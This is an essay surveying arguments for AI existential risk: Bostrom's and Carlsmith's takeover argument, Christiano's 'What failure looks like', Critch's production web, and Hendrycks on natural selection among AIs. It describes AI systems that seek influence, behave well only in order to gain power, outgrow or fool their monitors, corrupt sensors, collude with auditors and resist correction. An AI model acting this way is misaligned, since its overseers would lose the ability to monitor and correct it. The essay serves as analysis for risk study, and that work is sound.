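# Gradual disempowerment and multipolar failure: offshoots of the AI takeover argument or independent lines of risk?

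## The AI takeover argument and what it would mean to be independent of it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) step by step, without anyone ever seizing power. Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that results from interactions among many powerful AI systems, companies or states, not from any one of them alone. Researchers usually contrast both with the older idea of AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals take power from humanity and keep it.

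Researchers disagree about how deep the contrast goes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents its scenario as an alternative to takeover that requires no "coordinated power-seeking". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats such scenarios as a new class with its own pathway to catastrophe, though he doubts that they would play out as described, because they leave out organised resistance. Other researchers see them as the takeover argument with a slower timeline. Five accounts that reach the same conclusion from different premises give more reason to believe it than one account repeated by four others. Anyone estimating the total danger also has to know whether the risks should be added together.

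### The premises of the takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Reduced to its main steps, it runs as follows:

1. People will build very capable, goal-directed AI systems, which plan and act to bring about particular outcomes and do so better than humans.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from ours.
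3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so these systems will try to gain it and keep it.
4. They will be able to overcome human resistance.

If all of this is true, humanity loses control of its future for good.

The claim that an AI's goals may differ from ours draws on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goal it can have. A brilliant system's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom is explicit that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it does not show that anyone will build such a system. Predicting that AIs' goals will differ from ours also requires the premise that developers will find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend.

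Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as gaining power, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive until then, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since a later version of itself with another goal would stop working towards the present one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) finds that the conventional view often hinges on this thesis and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The paper repeats Bostrom's example of an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, which might eliminate humans to prevent them from switching it off. Behaviour that gains and keeps power because power serves almost any goal is called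 influence-seeking.

The premise about human resistance has more than one version. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of Bostrom's book, states that some superintelligent agent will probably acquire a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other power on Earth could stop it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, states only that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. This second version doesn't imply a single winner, so it leaves room for a takeover by several systems.

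*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a version of the argument with six premises, all about the period up to 2070. (1) It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would help those plans. (2) There will be strong incentives to build them. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. (5) This will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. (6) That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each premise is conditional on those before it. Carlsmith's rough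 probabilities came to about 5% overall, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

He does not think the argument requires a sudden jump in capabilities or one dominant actor, and he counts the power-seeking of many systems together. A scenario can therefore unfold slowly and involve many actors and still count as a takeover, but it must include AI systems that seek power because of their goals.

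That is also the point critics dispute most. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, and separates power-seeking from the claim that it would lead to permanent disempowerment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences blur a further distinction. Power may help with many goals, but it does not follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The takeover argument requires AI systems that care so little about such things that they would accept humanity's disempowerment in pursuit of their goals.

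Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this. He argues, in part, that language models understand instructions better than the old examples assume. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused with sensible reasons. One chat model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a much more capable agent would act. Even without that evidence, the argument needs a stronger claim than "useful for most goals". If Thorstad is right, the takeover argument loses much of its support, but this doesn't weaken an account of catastrophe that never relied on power-seeking.

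### Alignment, and the number of powers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves according to the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. What alignment requires depends heavily on which entity is meant. They sort cases by the number of humans who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that receive it, from single/single (one human stakeholder and one system) to multi/multi (more than one of each). An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough.

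Owner alignment means that an AI system does what its own user or owner wants. Researchers call this single-single alignment. It is close to "intent alignment", which means that a system tries to do what its operator wants. In the takeover argument, owner alignment fails because the system works towards something that none of its builders or owners asked for.

Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to economies, states and cultures. Societal alignment is the degree to which such a system produces what people want. They claim that today's systems respond to people to a fair degree, not that these systems are just. Part of this responsiveness comes from implicit alignment, which exists because institutions need human work, taxes, soldiers and attention. Owner alignment can exist without societal alignment. If every lender in a country had an AI that perfectly carried out its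 managers' wishes, and every manager wanted to sell as many loans as possible, borrowers could end up worse off even though no AI had disobeyed anyone.

The other pair of terms, unipolar and multipolar, describes how many powers there are. A unipolar world has one dominant power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A multipolar world has many powerful AI systems, companies or states. Neither term specifies what the powers want. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many advanced AI systems would survive a contest among themselves, assumes that all of them seek power and allows for either a unipolar or a multipolar outcome. "Multipolar" therefore does not mean "gradual", and an argument that predicts a multipolar catastrophe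 may still rest on every premise of the takeover argument.

### The gradual-loss accounts

In a gradual-loss account, humans lose control of their future step by step, without one decisive seizure of power. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a world in which optimisation for easily measured targets slowly displaces human judgement, while influence-seeking systems spread. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, sees the danger in competition, which pushes companies to automate until they form a "production web" that trades without needing humans, regardless of which companies or AI systems take each step. Kasirzadeh describes smaller AI-induced harms that accumulate and weaken society until an event triggers irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people largely because they needed people, and that AI will remove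 that need.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing superintelligence*, challenges the assumption that very capable AI has to take the form of goal-directed agents. He describes superhuman AI as many services that perform tasks, with agents as just one class of product. This model is not in itself a story of catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment and multipolar failure can lead to the same outcome as an AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. People might survive this loss and even prosper. An AI system could cause it by force, but it could also result from decades of delegation that nobody can reverse. The shared outcome is therefore no evidence that the arguments are the same, and judging whether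 they are requires comparing the steps that lead to it.

### Historical, logical and evidential dependence

An argument can depend on another in several ways, and the word "independent" hides the difference.

One argument depends historically on another if it came from it. A cook might learn to salt pasta water from her mother, who believes that salt makes water boil sooner. When the cook finds out that this is false, she keeps salting the water because the pasta tastes better. Her habit came from her mother's reasoning, but she doesn't need that reasoning to justify it. Similarly, Drexler developed his model in response to studies that pictured superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent, but his model drops that central assumption.

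One argument logically depends on another when it needs the other's premises. Suppose one guest reasons that Anna will be at dinner because Ben is coming and has promised her a lift. A second guest reasons that there will be wine because Ben is coming and always brings some. If Ben has flu, both arguments fail. Anna may still arrive by bus, since the failure of an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Similarly, refuting the claim that AI systems will seek power would not prove that humanity will keep control. It would remove one reason to expect humanity to lose control, along with any other argument that relies on the same claim.

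Two arguments are evidentially dependent if the same discovery would undermine both, even if neither relies on the other. For example, two colleagues might recommend the same restaurant without having discussed it. Neither has eaten there, but both have read the same newspaper review. If the owner turns out to have paid for that review, both recommendations lose their value.

Independence of this kind comes in degrees. The philosopher François Claveau discusses a definition on which pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. His example is a pair of physics experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, that tested whether neutrinos can travel faster than light. They used different detectors but the same beam from the CERN laboratory, so a fault in one detector would have spoiled one result, while a fault in the beam could have spoiled both.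 Arguments about AI may also share some potential weaknesses but not others. A takeover argument and a gradual-loss account might differ entirely on power-seeking, but the discovery that AI will never replace most human work would still damage both.

### Two illustrations in numbers

The figures in both examples are invented and are not estimates of AI risk.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability to the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and then meets two arguments for it. Suppose also that each argument, taken alone, multiplies the odds by 3. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule for updating is:

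new odds = old odds × factor for argument A × factor for argument B, given A

If the arguments are independent, B keeps its full factor of 3 after the reader has heard A, and the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%. If B only repeats A in other words, its factor is 1, and the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 1 = 1/3, or 25%. If they partly overlap and B's factor is 1.5, the probability is about 33%. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* gives a general account of independent support in terms of probability.

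An argument's descent from the takeover argument does not by itself reduce the second factor to 1. A writer who takes up the question after reading Bostrom, but argues from the economics of labour, may add nearly as much as one who has never heard of him. Even a writer who has never heard of him may add very little if they rely on the same doubtful premise.

The other example concerns the catastrophes themselves. Let there be two routes to disempowerment, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is:

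10% + 10% − the chance that both occur

If the routes are independent, both occur with a probability of 10% × 10% = 1%, and the total is 19%. If they occur in exactly the same worlds, the overlap and the total are both 10%. Overlap also changes what prevention can achieve. If the routes are independent, a policy that closes one completely and leaves the other unchanged lowers the total from 19% to 10%. If they always occur together, the same policy leaves the total at 10%, because the open route is present in every world where the closed one was. Only a policy that works on a cause common to both would lower it. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an examination of alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before any claim about overall risk.

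The two calculations can have different answers, because two warnings can rest on separate evidence even when the events they warn of tend to happen together. A plumber who warns of burst pipes and a road engineer who warns of ice rely on different knowledge, so a listener can count them as separate sources, but pipes burst and roads freeze on the same cold nights. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises this problem for safeguards. AI safety researchers increasingly favour defence in depth, which means combining several alignment techniques because none of them is certain to work. Two techniques that each fail in 10% of cases would both fail in 1% of cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% if the same conditions defeated both.

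## The view that gradual loss is the takeover argument retold

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), one of the best-known accounts of gradual loss. Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He instead describes failure in two parts, a slow loss of control ("going out with a whimper") and a sudden breakdown ("going out with a bang"). But he presents both as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and the takeover argument starts from the same failure.

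### Part I: getting what you measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. It requires understanding the problem, which trial and error can't replace. Christiano gives several such pairs: reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve the measured result.

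People will therefore give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Proxy failure begins when a more powerful search finds an easier way to improve the proxy than delivering the real thing. Profit is a fair sign that a company serves its customers, until manipulating them and capturing regulators becomes more profitable. A police force that aims for few complaints and a strong sense of security can get both by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators who want to seem to be solving problems can make the problems harder for voters to see.

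For a while, people notice these failures and correct them with better measures and outright bans. Then the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct, so people hand that job to machine learning, which also needs a measurable target. Eventually, Christiano writes, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals works against large attempts at repair. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people are getting richer and well-informed observers can reasonably doubt that the AI systems' long-term aims are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the end, human values are one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

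### Part II: systems that seek influence

Machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well in training. Once some of these policies understand the world well enough, a policy that seeks influence will also score well, because good scores are how a system gains influence. The score alone doesn't distinguish such a policy from one that scores well without seeking influence.

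Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system may settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to gain from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

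Influence-seeking behavior is hard to suppress once it has appeared. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Monitoring works only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. When humans can no longer keep up, the monitors have to be AI systems too, and training puts the same pressure on them to seem nice.

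In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful early on. Now and then one fails badly, for example an automated company that takes the money and disappears. People may get so good at fixing small failures that they never see a medium-sized one, which might have warned them. Meanwhile they come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together, which is called a correlated automation failure. That dependence gives the systems more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then causes a few of them to malfunction, their failures disrupt others, and the damage spreads. Christiano concedes that this might look much like an ordinary breakdown of a complex system, except that it leaves behind powerful influence-seekers that humans probably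 can't get rid of. He also describes a version without open destruction, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

### The case for descent

Part II of Christiano's account contains every premise of the takeover argument, including that capable AI systems have unintended goals and that humans can't stop them. Christiano no longer assumes that a single system gains a sudden lead, but Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument doesn't require that either.

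A reviewer on the forum LessWrong describes Part II of *What failure looks like* as the classic "treacherous turn", happening piecemeal across society and in many systems. Bostrom uses this term for the point at which an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. Until then, good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals would behave the same way to avoid being switched off. The only real change in Part II is that the turn can happen once humanity could not recover from many systems failing together, even if no single system is strong enough to defeat humanity.

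Christiano himself points to the connection. He says that none of the concerns in the post are novel, and that with fast enough progress his expectations would look more like the caricature he rejects, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world. His later talk about many AI systems operating in a world that humans struggle to understand is titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*.

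Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if "none of the concerns are novel," they didn't necessarily all come from the takeover argument, since the worry that people will game a target is much older than AI safety. Carlsmith lists Christiano's post with works by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, but only as examples of the worry that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

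A remark Christiano made in December 2021 is stronger evidence for this view. He told Filan on the podcast AXRP that, by default, he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. He expected this because he didn't think people would push back very hard. If they did, he thought, the result would look more like an outbreak of violent conflict. On this picture, the same misaligned systems can produce a quiet decline or an open fight, depending on how humans respond, so the gradual loss is a takeover that meets little resistance.

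### Whether Part I needs agents

Part I would be easier to separate from the takeover argument if its AI systems were not agents. Ngo (2021) initially read it that way in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. On his reading, competition would push people to use narrow tools, trained on measurable targets, until the harm added up to a catastrophe.

Ngo doubted that it could happen, because Christiano's examples seemed to require much more than narrow tools. To profit from extortion, a system would have to foresee whether the extortion would lead to an arrest months later. To hide police failures, it would have to keep surveys and studies from revealing them, even as inventive people tried to uncover them. A system that could do this would need reasoning about as general as a human's. Ngo saw no reason why such a system should be stuck with crude targets, since people can follow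 even vague instructions. Christiano could answer that these systems would learn the wrong goals and then resist correction, but Ngo wrote that this would be the standard concern about misaligned agents, not a separate one.

Christiano replied in the comments that he had never meant to draw this distinction. When Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, have a detailed understanding of the world and can adapt their behaviour to achieve goals, Christiano said yes. Humans do the trial and error in Part I, choosing systems by their results because they don't understand how the systems work. He added that if "agent" covers anything that steers the future, then he was talking about agents and agreed with the informal claim that reasoning without agency isn't concerning. Ngo had offered Facebook's news feed as an example of something that steers the future weakly, towards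 political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought it steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast, because it doesn't choose its actions for that long-term effect.

This moved the two closer together, and Ngo wrote that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. They still disagreed about generalisation, meaning which goal a system carries over from training into situations where nobody can score it reliably. A system that learns to follow instructions might end up trying to do what people ask, or whatever they would rate highly. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the system has a chance to fool someone.

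Ngo thought the first goal was more natural because, during most of training, a system deals with human instructions all the time, may have no concept of reward, and isn't good at deception. He also pointed out that developers can put much more effort into checking a deployed system than into checking each piece of training data. Whole academic disciplines might study the effects of the most powerful systems for years, and a system that had never trained on such checks would not have learned to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap, because developers would look for training methods that also do well on the more intensive checks. For instance, he thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. If people really tried, he put the chance of a good generalisation at no less than 25% to 50%, and no more than 50% to 75%.

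Those are wide ranges, and neither side had experiments that could settle the matter. The subject of the dispute is more informative, because by the end the discussion of Part I had turned to whether AI systems will have the goals their developers intend, which is a premise of the takeover argument. Christiano also said that the goals in Part I blend gradually into those in Part II. A system that pursues good ratings and plans far enough ahead has a reason to control whatever produces them.

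### Nearly the same events, with alignment as the cause

Christiano worked this link out in full in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted in April 2021. He had written it some months earlier and remembered to post it after reading Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He calls the two "similar in many ways", and much of his story could take place in Critch's production web. Machine learning runs factories, shipping, construction and investment. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives decide what to delegate and get their talking points from AI assistants. Each country could still shut the machinery down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals did the same.

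The difference is in how these machines become dangerous. People can no longer judge a factory design or a military plan on its merits, so they judge by results, and the early failures are visible. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages sent from it are reassuring.

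People respond sensibly each time, penalising fraud when it comes to light, adding cameras and other sensors, and auditing the auditors. AI systems learn to avoid anything that might ever lead to a report of trouble, and for years life is safer and richer by every available measure. But the systems' goal is to prevent reports of problems, which is different from preventing the problems. As machines take over building the sensors and interpreting what they record, humans lose the means to tell whether a lack of reports means a lack of problems. Finally, the systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the training data with perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving humanity dead or completely disempowered.

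Christiano calls this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people trained the systems for the wrong goal. He also considers a variant with an inner alignment failure, where systems learn a different goal from the one they were trained for. These systems behave well in training only to gain power for later use. He thinks the story stays much the same, though things usually go wrong somewhat earlier.

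Christiano's story has limited weight as a forecast, and he doesn't offer it as one. He deliberately made alignment harder, and society more competent, than he expected. But the story does show that a slow, economically driven catastrophe involving many actors can include a seizure of power. It also shows that the order of events reveals little about the cause. Critch emphasises competition and Christiano emphasises the machines' goals, but the story depends on both, since people keep delegating to systems they don't understand partly because competition makes it hard to stop. Separating the two causes requires asking what would have happened if every machine had done what its owner wanted, a question Critch and Christiano went on to debate.

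### What Part I does not take from the takeover argument

Part I begins with institutions, and its first steps don't depend on what AI systems want. Christiano told Ngo that firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of goals, and that the ones with easily measured goals tend to succeed and gain more resources. He assumed only that AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue than others, not that competition would intensify. This selection could continue even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

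Ngo thought the pattern held only where an organisation's success depends on somebody tracking a number. A company that chases revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP. Christiano answered that earning more money and surviving in the long run are themselves easy to measure. His answer defends the claim for companies but makes it less alarming, since a company that has to survive for decades can't rely on one crude number.

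The same pattern has appeared in American policing without any AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that tracked crime and police activity and influenced officers' pay and promotion. It helped make cities much safer at first, but officers later began to under-report crime. In one year, recorded crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough. An AI that perfectly obeyed a police chief whose career depends on recorded crime might produce the same false statistics, which would be owner alignment without societal alignment. Clarke worries in a footnote that Part I could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, though he doesn't pursue the idea. If he is right, Part I could happen in more cases than Christiano's own framing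 allows.

People eventually caught the officers who had falsified CompStat's numbers, so the loss of control was not permanent. Part I would be an existential catastrophe only if something permanently prevented correction. Clarke proposes five mechanisms. Whoever stops first loses out to competitors, people who profit from the systems capture the regulators, and it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Society also comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to do without it, and AI systems oppose attempts to take back influence. Clarke thinks the first three mostly explain why correction is delayed, and relies on the last two to explain why the loss would be permanent.

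His historical examples support different mechanisms. When people took up farming, their numbers grew and they pushed out hunter-gatherers. Farming may have made life worse for thousands of years, yet later generations could not go back, even with nobody opposing them, because there were too many of them and they had lost the skills. But the possible harm in this example is to well-being, and there is no suggestion that farmers lost control of their societies to anyone else.

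The colonisation of New Zealand more closely matches loss of control. Māori tribes had good reason to sell land for guns and tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in the wars that followed. Each sale could make sense to the seller while the Māori as a whole lost power. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. But the British had aims of their own, and once established they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The example therefore supports the takeover argument at least as well as it supports the case for a catastrophe without power-seeking.

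Some readers of Christiano's post conclude that Part I is a variety of the takeover argument. They argue that even if an economy depends completely on AI, people can prevent faults in its AI systems from becoming permanent as long as they can still spot and fix them, and that only systems that resist correction can lock faults in. Clarke expects much less resistance from AI that performs limited tasks, as in Drexler's services model. A police AI that only tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it has no reason to spend years changing public opinion.

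The objection assumes that people can still recognise faults and still have enough power to insist on repairs. Part I gives reasons to doubt the first assumption, because AI systems increasingly supply the information people would use to judge them, but it covers the second in less detail. An account without power-seeking would have to explain why people who knew what was wrong still could not fix it, even though their AI systems did not resist them.

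## The view that competition is enough

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, offers competition as the explanation. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he describes people who see and dislike where a process is heading but can't stop it, because others overtake anyone who holds back.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among several agents that tends to unfold regardless of which agent performs which step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front, who choose the path, can swap places with those behind without changing where the group ends up.

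Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop some dangerous processes involving AI. It might even be harder than changing the structure in which all the systems and companies operate, just as it is sometimes harder to talk one person out of going to a restaurant than to talk the whole group out of it.

Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room warm whichever window someone opens. Competitive pressure can do this in an economy. A company that automates becomes faster and cheaper, and its rivals have to copy it or lose business. It doesn't matter which company automates first, or whether managers or engineers are the first to lose their jobs. Critch advises against treating such processes as agents, and he doesn't think they are all bad. He supports a proposal for market-like competition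 to supply AI regulation, which he sees as an attempt to start a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) that protects society.

### The production web

Critch's main scenario begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and communications, and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find that it can run their staff almost without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

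The most automated companies can negotiate faster and handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include materials suppliers, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

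Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. Its real objectives are hidden in a large network of parameters that early training tuned for productive business practices. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts offer little help, because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are enjoying plenty of cheap goods.

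By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the companies' facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer need to appease humans, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Critch tells the story three times with different details:

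| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies automate first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| How the companies handle money | Digital currencies replace banks | As in 1a | Some banks automate themselves and keep up |
| Why regulation fails | Auditors have no paper trail | As in 1a | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax or fall behind |
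| How it ends | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

Version 1c comes closest to testing the idea, because some people in it ask their governments to shut the production web down. The governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

The three versions illustrate what Critch means by robustness, but they are weak evidence that a real economy would have it, because he chose how each one ends. All three also assume that governments fail to agree on common limits. Critch says that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. The argument therefore depends on how strong those forces are, especially on how much a company or country would lose by continuing to protect human interests.

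### A war nobody planned

Critch's other example is the flash war. Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each system automatically responds to any apparent attack by trying to annihilate the enemy and its allies. In the other, human officers watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

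Adding humans doesn't help because each side still answers major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the malfunction is fatal only because of the threats already in place.

This catastrophe is sudden, so a RAAP doesn't have to be gradual. The catastrophe also requires much less of AI than the takeover argument does, since a faulty warning system with no goals of its own would be enough to cause it.

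### What the argument leaves out

Reduced to its main steps, the argument behind the production web runs as follows:

1. AI will be able to do nearly all the work of running an economy, including management, faster and more cheaply than humans.
2. Companies that automate more will outcompete those that automate less, and countries that restrain their companies will fall behind.
3. Companies and governments will fail to agree on limits.
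4. Automated companies will become able to supply one another without human help.
5. They will use up what humans need, and by then humans will be unable to stop them.

None of these steps requires a single dominant agent, a plan to seize power or a sudden jump in capabilities. This argument differs from Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument because it does not depend on power-seeking.

That absence is clearer in the premises than in the stories. Even in version 1a, the companies have objectives that conflict with humanity's long-term survival, and they defend their facilities well. Critch describes a much faster version, 1d, in which automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in their second year. Some of the organisations leak information to gain bargaining power, and homeowners receive free cars, yachts and houses to deter them from supporting regulation. Armed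 drones visit national leaders to encourage them to accept a disarmament deal. This is hard to read as anything but influence-seeking, even if no organisation set out to rule the world.

Version 1d includes influence-seeking, so the production web is a poor test of whether competition alone is enough. This doesn't prove that the argument needs influence-seeking, since Critch may have added it only to make a fast story believable.

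### Many agents or one process

Critch says there would be two ways to explain the disaster if the production web destroyed humanity. One is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part but none bearing the main responsibility. The other is that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded humans, first from control and then from existence. He considers the two explanations compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body.

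The explanations suggest different remedies. If the cause is many agents, the natural remedy is to give all of them strong preferences against marginalising or destroying humanity. Aligning agents with their owners is not enough for this, since a company's board may not share those preferences. If the cause is the process, the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that researchers still have to work out what "tolerable" means in each industry.

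If the remedy for agents would work, then the production web does depend on what AI systems want, which links it to the takeover argument. But the takeover argument requires systems with goals that lead them to seek power, while the production web may require only systems that don't care enough about humanity to refuse profitable work.

Critch's later account relies on more than competition. In October 2024, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he called the gradual route "industrial dehumanization". He expected it to end in extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of humans would be okay with that. He proposed preserving industries that care for people, such as healthcare, so that they have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and enough wealth to defend that interest. The premise that some powerful people would accept extinction makes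 his account easier to believe in one respect, because it helps explain why governments might not act even when extinction is in sight.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch also gives personal estimates. He put the chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems at about 35%, and from gradually ceding control to AGI at an additional 50%, for a total of 85% by 2050. He could add the figures because the first includes every case in which an early loss of control leads to industrial dehumanization. This avoids double counting, but it doesn't show that the two risks have independent causes.

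### Natural selection among AI systems

The competitors in Critch's main story are companies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies a similar argument to the AI systems themselves. It starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, none of which requires genes:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
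- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users will want different systems. Developers will adapt existing systems or reuse their designs and training data. Systems that are more accurate, cheaper or more appealing will be "fitter" only in the sense that they will spread further.

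He thinks this process will favour some unpleasant traits. Suppose some companies tell their AI systems never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The systems with the looser rule have more options, so they will tend to do better whenever they can profit from breaking the law without being noticed. Other companies may then copy the most profitable systems without knowing why they are profitable.

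Small differences can add up. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of systems follow the looser rule and that each round of copying favours them by 10%. After *n* rounds, the odds that a randomly chosen system follows it are:

1/99 × 1.1ⁿ

The lawbreaking systems' share is then about 54% after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 100. But if people catch enough of these systems to put them at a 10% disadvantage, 1.1 becomes 0.9 and their share falls to about 0.005% after 50 rounds. Selection operates in both cases, so meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine which trait wins.

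This is close to the main objection that the philosophers Boudry and Friederich raise in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders removed aggressive ones. In their view, Hendrycks shows that natural selection in this broad sense applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what to breed. They don't claim that domestication guarantees safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

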